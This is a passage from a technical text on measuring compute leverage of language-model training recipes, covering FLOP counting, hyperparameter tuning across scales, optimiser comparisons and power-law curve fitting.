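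*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026), for example, extends the idea of a mixture of experts to attention in an architecture called Nestor. A router sends each token to some of eight "columns", and within a column the token attends only to the other tokens sent there. If a token uses a fraction φ of the columns, attention takes about φ times the usual FLOPs. Nestor uses the saved compute for an extra layer and other changes. With contexts of 4,096 tokens, it uses 1 to 2 percent fewer FLOPs than the baselines when attention is counted, but 4 to 8 percent more when only the matrices are counted.

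An ordinary mixture-of-experts model would need 1.13 to 1.29 times as much compute to match Nestor's loss, according to its fitted curve. Counting only the matrices would reduce the 1.13 to between 1.03 and 1.07. The wider count, which includes attention, is appropriate here because the saving in attention is real and is part of the design.

Chu and colleagues leave out the output head, though, and their vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Adding the head would raise the FLOP count by about 70 percent for their smallest models and 13 percent for their largest. Nestor and the baseline have identical heads, but the baseline needs a larger training run to match Nestor, and the head makes up a smaller share of that run's FLOPs. Including the head would therefore lower the reported 1.17 at the smallest scale to about 1.15.

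The effect of context length is clearest when the finished models are trained further on longer documents. This training extended the context from 4,096 tokens to as many as 65,536, with the baselines receiving half a billion tokens at each length. Nestor broadly kept its existing advantage when it received the same number of tokens as the baselines, but its advantage grew with context length when it received the same number of FLOPs.

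The reason is that the saving pays for more training. Let S₀ be the context length at which the baseline's attention costs as much as everything else. For networks of equal shape, the same compute then covers

(S₀ + S) / (S₀ + φS)

times as many tokens at context length S. This factor rises towards 1/φ, which is about 1.4 for Nestor. At 32,768 tokens, the version with 500 million active parameters needs 0.84 times the baseline's FLOPs per token, so it can train on 19 percent more. The gain was largest when the extra tokens came from new documents, but repeating the old ones also helped. A comparison at equal tokens would have missed this growth, and so would 6ND.

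### Experts, repeated layers and extra passes

Counting FLOPs for a mixture-of-experts model requires counting its active parameters and adding the router's arithmetic. The router adds only about 1 percent to the FLOPs of a layer with a width of 1,280 and 256 experts, like the largest in one of Tian and colleagues' experiments.

A small inconsistency between FLOP formulas can distort leverage when it affects one model more than the other. In Tian and colleagues' appendix, the formula for routed experts corresponds to three matrices per expert, while the formula for shared experts (which process every token) corresponds to two. This may only be a misprint. If the shared experts also have three matrices and the calculations used the printed formula, the compute of the largest configuration would be understated by 4 to 5 percent. The dense baseline has no shared experts, so leverage would be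 too high by about the same percentage. The printed attention formula also seems to omit the output projection, but this affects both kinds of model, so most of the error cancels.

According to Tian and colleagues' fits, at 10^20 FLOPs the optimally sized mixture-of-experts model uses about 35 percent less compute per token than the optimally sized dense model and trains on 54 percent more tokens. Computation that takes the same number of FLOPs per token in both models, such as the output head, is therefore a larger share of the mixture-of-experts model's total. Leaving it out of both counts makes the mixture-of-experts model look somewhat better than it is.

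A looped transformer's parameter count doesn't determine its compute, because each token can pass through the same layers several times. If the 73-million-parameter model ran its ten layers twice for every token, it would need 79 percent more FLOPs, but 6ND would stay the same. An apparent leverage of 1.5 would then be a true leverage of 0.84. The correct count multiplies each layer's FLOPs by the number of times a token passes through it, for both the forward and backward passes.

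Some training methods add forward passes. One extra pass through the same network, without a backward pass, raises the total from three units to four. If such a method needed 20 percent fewer tokens, its leverage would be 0.94, not the 1.25 that counting tokens alone would give. The extra pass can also run through a different network, as in distillation, where a small model learns from the predictions of a larger one. If the 6.8-billion-parameter model produced predictions for the 73-million-parameter model, each token would take about 24 times as much compute as the small model's own training. Developers might reasonably divide that compute among several small models, or leave it out if the predictions already exist, but they should state which they did when they report the leverage.

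Counts of training FLOPs normally exclude the extra arithmetic from recomputing parts of the forward pass to save memory. Recomputation doesn't change what the model learns, and developers can usually do it with either recipe.

### Optimiser arithmetic

The Chinchilla list has no term for the optimiser. The omission is negligible for AdamW, which uses only a dozen or so operations per parameter at each step, while the forward and backward passes use six per parameter for every token. With half a million tokens in a step, AdamW accounts for a few millionths of the training FLOPs.

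Muon does more work. At each step it applies an iterative procedure to the update for each matrix, usually five times. For a square matrix of width d, one iteration takes three matrix products, or 6d³ FLOPs, so five take 30d³. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6d²B. The overhead is therefore

30d³ / (6d²B) = 5d/B.

For the smallest networks in the HyperP experiments, which have a width of 1,024, Muon's overhead is 2 percent with the smallest batch (about 262,000 tokens) and 0.2 percent with the usual batch of 2 million tokens. AdamW has no comparable overhead, so Muon's does not cancel when AdamW is the baseline. It is small enough to ignore for a leverage of 1.4 but worth including for a leverage of 1.03 measured with small batches.

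### How counting helped cause the Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

The disagreement over how to divide compute between model size and data is the best-known consequence of a choice about how to count compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 when they corrected for batch size, and to the power 0.88 when they did not.

Porian and colleagues ran experiments with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. Kaplan's count was too low by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. On the dataset discussed earlier, the optimal number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 with Kaplan's count and from 9 to 232 when the count included the output head. On a second dataset, including the head lowered the exponent by a similar amount, from 0.86 to 0.70.

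Leaving out the head undercounts the FLOPs used to train small models. At a small budget, the analysis therefore favours a very small model trained on a lot of text. This bias shrinks as models grow, because the head accounts for a smaller share of the FLOPs, so the best model size seems to rise faster with compute than it does.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion by calculation. A simplified version of their calculation shows how large the effect is. It uses the refitted Chinchilla formula, a vocabulary of 32,000 and networks 64 times as wide as they are deep (for example, 20 layers with a width of 1,280). If the layers have N parameters, the embedding matrix has about 55,900 × N^(1/3). The embedding matrix is 5.6 times as large as the rest of the network when N is 1 million, but only 6 percent as large when N is 1 billion. The loss depends on all the parameters, while the compute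 budget is 6ND, which excludes the embedding parameters, as in Kaplan's count.

Under this budget, the loss is lowest with N = 1 million and 1.9 billion tokens at 1.1 × 10^16 FLOPs, and with N = 1 billion and 26 billion tokens at 1.6 × 10^20 FLOPs. Model size grows by a factor of 1,000 while counted compute grows by a factor of 14,000, which gives an average exponent of 0.72. The same formula gives 0.51 when the budget includes all parameters. Changing the counting convention alone can therefore bring Chinchilla's result very close to Kaplan's corrected figure.

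Porian and colleagues attribute less of the gap to counting, partly because they set out to explain the uncorrected exponent of 0.88. In their experiments, including the head in the FLOP count accounts for 40% to 50% of the total drop in the exponent, though this share might have differed if they had made their changes in another order.

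## Training every run near its best

The rest of the drop in Porian and colleagues' exponent came from better-tuned training. Poor tuning can also distort leverage. If some baseline runs had the wrong settings, the fitted curve reflects those settings as well as the recipe.

### How bad settings bend a curve

If poor settings waste 20 percent of the compute in every run of a ladder, the losses follow E + A·(0.8C)^(−b). The floor and exponent are unchanged, and the coefficient is slightly larger. Like a counting error, this waste cancels out of the leverage if both recipes share it. If only the baseline's runs waste compute this way, the leverage is 25 percent too high at every scale.

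Waste is rarely that even, because the best settings move with size. Near the best learning rate η*, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance on a logarithmic scale:

L(η) ≈ L(η*) + κ·(ln(η/η*))²,

where κ is the sensitivity of the run. Suppose a developer finds the best learning rate for the smallest model and keeps it for the whole ladder, while η* falls as C^(−s). The excess loss is then κs²·(ln(C/C₀))², where C₀ is the budget of the smallest run. It starts at zero and grows along the ladder, so the curve flattens, and a power-law fit returns a smaller exponent, a higher floor or both. Tuning on the largest model has the opposite effect. The small runs then do worse than they should, and the curve looks too steep.

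Small errors in the learning rate raise the loss only slightly, because the increase grows with the square of the error. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, the source of the HyperP rules, tested how many learning rates a sweep needs. Five were enough to estimate the best rate to within about 4 percent on average, and the error in the estimated loss was then only 0.001 nats. Larger errors raise the loss much more, especially in deep networks. With one set of rules, using a learning rate of 0.020 instead of the best value raised the loss by 0.023 nats in an 8-layer network and by 0.098 nats in a 20-layer one.

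Even a constant penalty in nats distorts the trend, because the same gap corresponds to a larger multiple of compute at larger budgets. The study's Muon baseline closely follows a curve with a floor of 1.23 and an exponent of 0.116. If every baseline run had finished 0.01 nats too high, a method no better than well-tuned Muon would have a leverage of 1.07 at 2 × 10^19 FLOPs and 1.14 at 6 × 10^21, so it would appear to improve with scale.

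### What has to change along the ladder

The learning rate usually matters most, and theory partly explains how to scale it. AdamW changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. A layer's output is a sum over its inputs, and the weight changes line up with those inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. At the same learning rate, the output of a layer with twice as many inputs therefore changes twice as much. Making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width prevents this. The resulting rules, called the maximal update parametrisation (µP), let developers tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one, which is known as hyperparameter transfer.

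*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* derives such rules for several matrix-based optimisers. For Muon, a layer's learning rate should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of its output width to its input width, so it stays constant when both widths grow by the same factor.

The learning rate needs a separate rule for depth. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total. If each output is multiplied by a factor α and the optimiser's updates have a fixed size, a step at learning rate η changes the result of a network with ℓ layers by about ℓ·α·η. With the common choice α = 1/√ℓ, the learning rate must fall as 1/√ℓ to keep this change the same size as depth grows.

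No comparable theory covers the number of training tokens, so researchers measure its effect on the best learning rate. In the HyperP experiments, with the batch size fixed at 2 million tokens, the best learning rate for a model of 208 million parameters fell from 0.0152 with 10.4 billion tokens to 0.0064 with 166 billion, or as T^(−0.32) for T tokens. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, also found that longer runs need a lower learning rate at a fixed batch size. But when they chose both settings together, the best learning rate rose slightly with the number of tokens, because the best batch size grew as T^0.46 and larger batches allow larger steps. This is compatible with the HyperP experiments, in which the best learning rate at a fixed number of tokens grew as B^0.56 for batch size B. The batch growth that Ajroldi and colleagues found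 would therefore cancel most of the fall and leave about T^(−0.06).

Borrowing an exponent from another study is therefore risky. *How to scale your HEP ML models* lists five sets of published rules, in which the exponent for the best batch size ranges from 0.33 to 0.82 and the exponent for the best learning rate from −0.28 to +0.31. The five sets also differ in optimiser, tuning procedure and the settings held fixed.

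Batch size has little effect on loss over a wide range, as long as the learning rate is retuned for each batch size. In the HyperP experiments at 208 million parameters, the best loss varied by only 0.004 nats across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, while the best learning rate tripled.

Loss is more sensitive to weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. In the same experiments, setting weight decay to four times its best value raised Muon's loss from 2.479 to 2.500, a difference equivalent to about 16 percent of compute on the Muon curve. According to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, the shrinkage per step should be inversely proportional to the width for all the optimisers tested.

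### Completed schedules

The learning rate also changes within a run, usually rising during a short warmup and then falling to a small value by the end. A good part of the improvement comes during the fall, when the steps become smaller and less noisy, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point. *How to scale your HEP ML models* describes the best-loss curve as a line through the endpoints of separate runs, each tuned for its own length, so a single run reaches the curve only at its end.

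Ajroldi and colleagues held the learning rate constant after the warmup and lowered it over the last 20 percent of the tokens. One long run could then supply the first part of several shorter schedules, which roughly halved the compute their experiments needed. The decay phases still took 78.6 percent of their total compute. They could have skipped these phases if decay lowered every loss by the same amount.

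Results from their 47-million to 1.7-billion-parameter models rule this out. The gain from decay was larger for larger models, longer runs and higher learning rates, and usually for smaller batches, so a curve fitted to undecayed checkpoints would have the wrong slope as well as the wrong height. Decay also changed the best settings. The lowest learning rate on the grid always gave the lowest loss before decay, but the best rate afterwards was up to four times as high. Tuning on mid-run losses would therefore have led to poor settings for the finished model.

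Changing the weight decay alone can also make loss curves cross partway through a run. Wen and colleagues show that the loss can fall faster early on and then level off at a higher value. They recommend comparing optimisers only on final checkpoints. If the baseline's curve includes unfinished runs and the method's runs are complete, the baseline's curve is too high and the leverage is inflated.

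### The HyperP experiment

The HyperP study shows most directly how these settings affect leverage. It uses MuonH, a variant of Muon that rescales each weight matrix after every step to keep its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) constant. Weight decay then has almost no effect, because it only shrinks the matrix and the rescaling reverses that. At the smallest size, MuonH reached a loss of 2.475 without weight decay tuning, while Muon reached 2.479 with its best weight decay.

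The HyperP rules scale the learning rate of MuonH's hidden layers as 1/(T^0.32·√ℓ) and multiply each layer's contribution by 1/√(2ℓ). They need no adjustment for width.

The main experiment compared three ways of training dense models with 208 million to 3.8 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a public text collection, at 50 tokens per parameter. The baseline was Muon with published rules for width, depth and weight decay. The other two methods were MuonH with the HyperP rules and plain MuonH without them. For each method, the researchers tried six learning rates at the smallest size and used the best one to train all the sizes. The table's last column divides plain MuonH's learning rate by an estimate of its best value, which combines the optima measured at each depth with the T^(−0.32) rule.

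| Parameters | FLOPs | Muon loss | MuonH + HyperP loss | Leverage | Plain MuonH loss | Leverage | Plain MuonH: learning rate ÷ estimated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 million | 2.14 × 10^19 | 2.4777 | 2.4804 | 0.99 | 2.4845 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| 570 million | 1.49 × 10^20 | 2.2257 | 2.2192 | 1.04 | 2.2099 | 1.19 | 1.2 |
| 1.24 billion | 6.59 × 10^20 | 2.0671 | 2.0526 | 1.16 | 2.0500 | 1.17 | 1.8 |
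| 2.31 billion | 2.19 × 10^21 | 1.9591 | 1.9311 | 1.35 | 1.9558 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| 3.8 billion | 5.96 × 10^21 | 1.8785 | 1.8365 | 1.58 | 1.9015 | 0.70 | 3.2 |

With HyperP, the leverage rises steadily to 1.58. Without it, the leverage of the same optimiser on the same data peaks at 1.19 and then falls to 0.70. The last column suggests that the learning rate is the reason. Plain MuonH's learning rate started below its best value, came closest to it at the second size, where leverage was highest, and was about three times too high by the end. A developer who stopped at 1.24 billion parameters would have preferred plain MuonH.

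The fitted floors also differ. They are 0.85 nats for MuonH with HyperP, 1.23 for Muon and 1.62 for plain MuonH, so changing only the learning-rate rules moved MuonH's floor by 0.77 nats. Five points determine a floor poorly, but at least part of this difference arose because the learning rate bent the curve.

The leverage of 1.58 is uncertain, because a curve with the published floor of 1.23 passes within 0.001 nats of all five Muon losses but gives a leverage of 1.78 at a loss of 1.8365. The study may have fitted or weighted the points differently. The advantage grows with scale under either estimate.

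More importantly, the Muon baseline may not have been at its best. Its rules cover width and depth but don't lower the learning rate for longer runs, and the largest run used about 18 times as many tokens as the smallest. If Muon follows the same T^(−0.32) rule as MuonH, its learning rate was about 2.5 times too high in the largest run. How much such an error would raise Muon's loss at that size is unknown. For MuonH with 24 layers and 10.4 billion tokens, a learning rate 1.4 times too high raised the loss by 0.020 nats, about half of the 0.042-nat gap that corresponds to the leverage of 1.58. Some of that leverage may therefore come from the T^(−0.32) rule, which Muon could use too. One more Muon run at the largest size with a lower learning rate would test this.

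### Architectures under the same rules

The study also used HyperP to train a mixture-of-experts ladder in which each token uses one-eighth of the experts. It reports a leverage of 3.38 over dense models at the largest budget and a floor of 0.87. The text refers only to dense models in general, but the accompanying chart shows leverage over the Muon baseline. If the 3.38 is also relative to Muon, it includes the gain from HyperP as well as from the experts.

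Differences between dense architectures were much smaller. The researchers compared a plain transformer with two other versions, one that normalises the queries and keys in attention and one that also adds a learned gate to the attention output. Each used its own best learning rate, found in a sweep at the smallest size. The version with both changes began with an advantage of 0.023 nats. Its leverage peaked near 1.15 at an intermediate size and then shrank.

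These ladders had only four sizes, so the researchers fitted a power law without a floor, which may have created part of the peak. Real losses flatten on logarithmic axes, so a straight line fitted to them is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. Fitting such a line to the four smallest Muon runs in the table gives Muon a leverage over itself of 1.10 at the second size and 0.92 at the fourth. A gain of 1.15 that rises and falls in the same way is therefore weak evidence that the benefit disappears with scale.

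A comparison of mixture-of-experts designs shows that tuning can affect loss more than architecture does. At the smallest size, adding a shared expert and changing how the experts' outputs are weighted gave almost the same loss when used separately, and using both was better by 0.006 nats. When the researchers retrained the combined design with a learning rate of 0.010 instead of 0.014, it did worse than either simpler design at 0.014, so they would have rejected the better design if they had tuned only the simpler ones.

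### One ratio of tokens to parameters, or one for each recipe

HyperP's ladders use 50 tokens per parameter throughout, and the study names as a limitation its assumption that the Chinchilla law is compute-optimal for its setup. A fixed ratio gives a usable curve, but not necessarily the compute-optimal frontier. The Chinchilla formula gives an estimate of the cost. Let r be the natural logarithm of the ratio used divided by the best ratio. At fixed compute, the model is then smaller than the best one by a factor of e^(−r/2), and the number of tokens is larger by e^(r/2). Expanding the two penalties around their minimum gives

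ln(wasted-compute factor) ≈ (α + β)·r²/8.

With the refitted exponents, α + β is 0.714, so training on 50 tokens per parameter when 20 would be best takes about 8 percent more compute to reach the same loss. If both recipes have the same best ratio, this extra compute cancels out of the leverage.

However, the best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ between recipes. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* found an optimum of 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon on the same dataset. A faster optimiser learns more from each token, so it reaches diminishing returns sooner and benefits more from a larger model. At a common ratio of 20, the formula gives a waste of 5 percent for Adam and 9 percent for Muon, so Muon's measured leverage is about 4 percent too low. At a ratio of 50, the error is about 8 percent. These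 errors are small compared with a leverage of 1.4, but as large as some reported architectural gains.

The ratio can also change which method wins. Wen and colleagues trained models on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, and a few on sixteen times. Muon was the best optimiser up to four times, but SOAP and Kron, two other matrix-based optimisers, overtook it at eight. A developer who plans to train a small model far beyond the compute-optimal ratio should therefore compare recipes at the ratio they plan to use.

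Chen and colleagues fitted a separate ratio of training tokens to parameters for each architecture. At each of five compute budgets, they trained models of five sizes, adjusting the token count to keep compute equal, and fitted a quadratic to the five losses to find the best ratio. The best ratio did not change detectably with scale, so they used one rounded value for each architecture: 5 tokens per parameter for a standard transformer, 6 for most variants, and 7 or 8 for those that gain layers during training. The result wasn't very sensitive to this choice. For one growing model, using 6 instead of 8 changed the compute needed by less than about 5 percent.

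Such a fit takes 25 runs per architecture, or roughly 10^20 FLOPs in their case, about as much as the largest run on the ladder. For the HyperP ladder, training five sizes at each of the three smallest budgets would take 4.1 × 10^21 FLOPs per method, or 46 percent of the compute for the method's whole ladder. Using only the two smallest budgets would reduce this to 9 percent, but would make a drift with scale hard to detect. Both figures assume that the learning rate transfers correctly between model sizes. Otherwise, each of these runs would need its own learning-rate sweep.

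Mistuned optimiser settings did more harm in Chen and colleagues' experiments. One of their variants has the same parameter count and FLOPs as a standard transformer but normalises the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier output. With settings tuned for it, its leverage rose from 1.12 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.25 at 10^20. With the standard transformer's settings, its loss was 0.0078 nats higher at the tuning size, and its improvement in the exponent disappeared. Tuning each architecture took two rounds of eight or nine sweeps, with eight short runs per sweep.

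### A recipe from particle physics

*How to scale your HEP ML models* sets out the strictest version of this approach. Its models classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, by the type of particle that started them. Comparisons hold only the compute budget fixed, and each design uses the model size, amount of data, network shape, batch size and learning rate that work best for it.

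The procedure keeps the number of runs manageable by removing one dependence at a time. µP-style rules first make the best learning rate independent of width, and a small correction handles depth. The researchers then sweep batch size, learning rate and training length at a single reference size and fit

η* = η_base · (b/b_ref)^κ · (T_ref/T)^λ,

where b is the batch size and T the number of tokens. (The exponent κ here is unrelated to the sensitivity κ above.) Next they choose the best batch size for each training length and the best ratio of width to depth for each model size. Only after that do they train a grid of model and dataset sizes to find the frontier.

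The comparison of training objectives shows why each design needs its own settings. One model learned only to classify jets, while the other also learned four additional tasks, such as identifying where particle tracks originated. At the reference point, the second model's best learning rate was twice as high, and it changed more slowly with both batch size and training length. The second model also did best with more parameters and less data at a given compute budget. When each model used its own best settings, the second had lower classification loss at every budget. Comparing them at equal model size and data would have ignored both their different optima and the extra compute used by the additional tasks.

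The guide also warns that a good fit is not evidence of good tuning. Increasing only the width of the network produced a clean power law, even though every model had the wrong shape and a higher loss than necessary. The distance from the optimum changed smoothly with size, so the problem was not visible in the curve. An earlier study of the same jet classifier had concluded that the best model size grows only as C^0.10. With tuned settings and more data, the exponent was about 0.5, close to Chinchilla's.

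### Optimiser speedups against a tuned baseline

Research on optimisers has the longest record of weak baselines. Wen and colleagues list ten papers that report speedups over AdamW, most of them twofold. Several of those papers used a version of the GPT-3 training recipe as the baseline. Raising only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW about twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as most of those claimed.

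To avoid this, they tuned every optimiser by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, until nothing helped further. In one example, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 nats, at a reasonable starting configuration, to 3.263. With a compute exponent of 0.05, that is equivalent to about 24 percent more compute. Copying AdamW's settings to the other optimisers would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each update. Against this tuned AdamW, the best speedup fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew, and a fit to the AdamW and Muon runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

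*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* disputes the decline. It used the same network shapes, tuned each optimiser extensively at 190 million parameters, then scaled the learning rate with µP and the weight decay as 1/width. Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo, kept a leverage of about 1.4 over AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the learning rate and weight decay stayed constant, the advantage disappeared quickly. When Muon's learning rate followed the 1/width rule that suits AdamW, its leverage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. The researchers also tried doubling and halving the transferred settings on the larger models, and neither change improved any of the four optimisers.

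A comparison that looks fair may favour AdamW because many implementations multiply the weight decay by the learning rate. Under µP, AdamW's learning rate falls with width, so its effective weight decay falls as it should without further adjustment. Muon's learning rate stays constant in the hidden layers, so its effective weight decay also stays constant and becomes too strong as the model grows.

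Wen and colleagues' procedure may have missed this effect. They retuned a setting at larger sizes only if no single value came within 0.0064 nats of the best loss in all their small-scale tests. By this rule, they retuned weight decay for AdamW but only the learning rate for Muon. At a loss of 3, 0.0064 nats is equivalent to about 4 percent of compute, too little to explain the difference between 1.1 and 1.4. The penalty could be larger at 1.2 billion parameters, where they predicted the settings from smaller models and reported a full sweep only for AdamW.

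Other differences between the studies don't obviously explain the disagreement. Wen and colleagues used larger batches, which should favour matrix-based optimisers. Much of their evidence at 1.2 billion parameters also comes from longer runs, which increased these optimisers' advantage at smaller sizes. Incorrectly scaled Muon settings could therefore plausibly explain the decline, though nobody has confirmed this by retuning Muon in Wen and colleagues' setup. Neither study gives much evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

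### Equal effort or equal distance from the optimum

A fair comparison could mean tuning both recipes by the same amount, or tuning each until both are equally close to their best. Wen and colleagues aim for the second, since they keep tuning until further changes stop helping. The HyperP experiment is closer to the first, because it uses the same six learning rates for each method and doesn't retune at larger sizes.

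The two standards can produce opposite rankings, even within one study. When the learning rate was carried over from a single small sweep, HyperP clearly beat plain MuonH at the largest size. But the researchers also swept the learning rate at every size with 10.4 billion tokens, with and without the depth rule that HyperP uses. With each version at its best learning rate, the one without the rule had a lower loss at all five sizes, by 0.003 to 0.007 nats. So the depth rule slightly raises the lowest loss the optimiser can reach, but it lets developers find a good learning rate without sweeping the large models.

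Equal tuning effort suits a developer who can afford only one large run, and it rightly favours a method that has few settings or works well across a wide range of them. But the result depends heavily on the starting settings. AdamW's defaults reflect much of the tuning done over years of use, while a new optimiser may start with a poor guess. The comparison can also favour the new method, when its inventors know its settings well and take the baseline's from an old paper.

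Equal distance from the optimum is the better standard for judging what a recipe can do. The definition of leverage implies this standard, since C_base should be the compute that a competent user of the baseline would need. Nobody knows the optimum of a large run, so researchers have to test indirectly how close they are. Doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, one change at a time, takes four extra runs per recipe at the largest size the compute budget allows. If any of these runs improves the loss noticeably, the ladder needs retuning before the leverage means much.

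Leverage also excludes the compute used for tuning. If a method has a leverage of 1.25 but needs a fifth of the total budget for sweeps that the baseline doesn't need, the sweeps cancel the gain for a single model. A developer who uses the same settings for many models can spread the tuning compute across them.

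## Fitting the loss curve

Calculating leverage requires fitting a curve to the training FLOPs and final validation loss of the finished baseline runs. Researchers must choose which runs to include, which formula to fit, which error to minimise and how to search for the best constants. If a method has a small advantage, these choices can change its estimated leverage by more than the advantage itself.

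### Which runs enter the fit

The simplest approach is to fit the curve to the final losses from a scaling ladder, with one finished run at each model size. The HyperP study and Karypis and colleagues' LeRoPE study both do this. Each point comes from a single run, so that run's noise enters the fit without being averaged out.

Another option is to train several model sizes at each budget and fit a parabola to their losses:

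L = p₀ + p₁·ln N + p₂·(ln N)².

The parabola's lowest point is at ln N = −p₁/(2p₂), where the loss is p₀ − p₁²/(4p₂). This minimum becomes the budget's point on the curve. Fitting a parabola averages noise over several runs, and the minimum can lie between the sizes that were trained. But the fit needs at least three runs per budget, and a parabola describes the losses well only near the minimum.

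Fitting the lower envelope of the losses recorded during each run takes less compute. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes on text and images together. At each of many compute budgets, they took the lowest smoothed training loss of any model, then fitted a power law with a floor to these values. This gives many points from few runs, but points from the same run share its errors, so the usual error estimates are far too small. Taking the lowest of several noisy values also favours those that are low by chance. Most of the points come from the middle of a run, before the learning rate has decayed.

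Whether to include the smallest runs needs a separate decision, because they can greatly change the fitted floor. *ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of fitting the same image-generation runs. Nearly every method put the best ratio of training tokens to parameters between 183 and 202, but the floor was much less stable. Dropping the smallest model from the paper's main fit moved the floor from 0.387 to 0.005 (in squared error, not nats) and the exponent from 0.037 to 0.014. Yet the two curves differ by less than half a percent between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOPs.

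### Two constants, three or more

The power law without a floor, L = A·C^(−b), is the easiest to fit. It is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so linear regression gives both constants. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a narrow range of compute, but real losses flatten over a wide range, which biases the fit.

Adding the floor E allows the curve to bend, and the bend is the only evidence the runs give about E. Suppose a baseline has three runs, each with the same multiple of the previous run's compute. The loss above the floor then shrinks by the same factor twice, so (L₂ − E)² = (L₁ − E)(L₃ − E), and

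E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂).

The denominator measures the bend in the curve. In the earlier worked example, where the floor is 0.641, the losses at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs are 2.784, 2.519 and 2.286 nats, and the denominator is only 0.033. An error of 0.002 nats in the middle run's loss would move the estimated floor to 0.38 if the loss were too high, or to 0.84 if it were too low.

Spreading the three runs over a factor of 1,000 in compute instead of 100 narrows this range to between 0.53 and 0.74. Adding runs within the original span helps less, because they only average out noise. However, a wider span usually means including smaller models, which may not follow the same power law.

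Formulas with more constants need more runs. If there are as many constants as runs, the fitted curve passes through every point even if the formula is wrong.

| Formula | Constants | Fewest runs that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| A·C^(−b) | 2 | 3 |
| E + A·C^(−b) | 3 | 4 |
| Two power laws that meet at a break, no floor | 4 | 5 |
| E + A·C^(−b) + F·C^(−f) | 5 | 6 |
| E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 | 6, with varied tokens per parameter |
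| E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | 6 | 7, with varied tokens per parameter |

A useful estimate needs more than these minimums. Ferbach and colleagues fitted the sum of two power laws to five optimisers, with about ten model sizes for each and a single floor shared by all five. Karypis and colleagues had only five sizes, too few to test that formula. They tried a power law with a break, but it fitted about half as well as the one with a floor. Its exponents on the two sides of the break were also nearly equal, so their runs give no reason to prefer a break.

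### Which error to minimise

Least squares in loss gives an error of 0.01 nats the same weight at every size. Least squares in log loss gives equal percentage errors the same weight, since ln L − ln L̂ is close to (L − L̂)/L, where L̂ is the fitted loss. If the loss falls from 3.4 to 2.3 nats along a ladder, the log-loss fit therefore counts an error of 0.01 nats about twice as much at the largest size as at the smallest. This makes log loss mildly better for estimating leverage, which usually matters most at the largest size.

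Many studies use the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. For an error x in log loss, it is

x²/2 if |x| ≤ δ, and δ·(|x| − δ/2) otherwise.

The threshold δ matters a lot. Ajroldi and colleagues use 0.001, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for Chinchilla. At a loss of 2.5 nats, this corresponds to a residual of 0.0025 nats, about the size of the noise between runs. Videau and colleagues use 0.05, which corresponds to 0.125 nats at the same loss. Few finished runs fall that far from a reasonable curve, so their fit is practically least squares in log loss.

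A small threshold makes sense when fitting hundreds of runs, a few of which may have gone wrong. It is riskier for a ladder of five runs, because a curve with three constants can pass almost exactly through three of them and miss the other two. If it misses the largest run, every leverage computed at that scale will be wrong.

### Searching for the best constants

Fitting E + A·C^(−b) takes only a simple search over b. With b fixed, the formula is linear in E and A, so ordinary regression finds both. Wu and colleagues run this regression for each b in a grid and keep the exponent with the smallest error. The errors across the grid also show how precisely the runs determine the exponent.

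The two-variable formulas are harder to fit. Researchers usually use L-BFGS, an algorithm that starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. According to Videau and colleagues, it can fail because the constants differ in size by orders of magnitude, the error surface is very flat, and a change in one constant can make up for a change in another. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many starting points. Ajroldi and colleagues used 2,000 for the Chinchilla formula.

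Limits on the constants can also affect the result. In one of Videau and colleagues' comparisons, which uses only the lower-compute runs, the Chinchilla formula's A is 10,000 in every fit, the largest value the search allowed. The formula's large errors in that comparison, up to 14.6 percent, may therefore come partly from the limit.

The best-known fitting mistake occurred in the search for Chinchilla's published constants. The search stopped early because the error function was scaled so small that slow progress satisfied the stopping rule. Besiroglu and colleagues also found the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the Chinchilla paper had a few hundred.

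Even a correct search leaves the Chinchilla floor uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 1.82 nats. Videau and colleagues got 1.91 with the same formula and nearly the same data, but they held out the largest models and longest runs and used the larger Huber threshold.

Readers often can't check these choices. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that 45 fitted a power law and most left out details needed to reproduce their results. A paper that reports leverage should include at least the baseline's compute budgets and losses, so that anyone can refit the curve in minutes.

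### Five sizes and three constants

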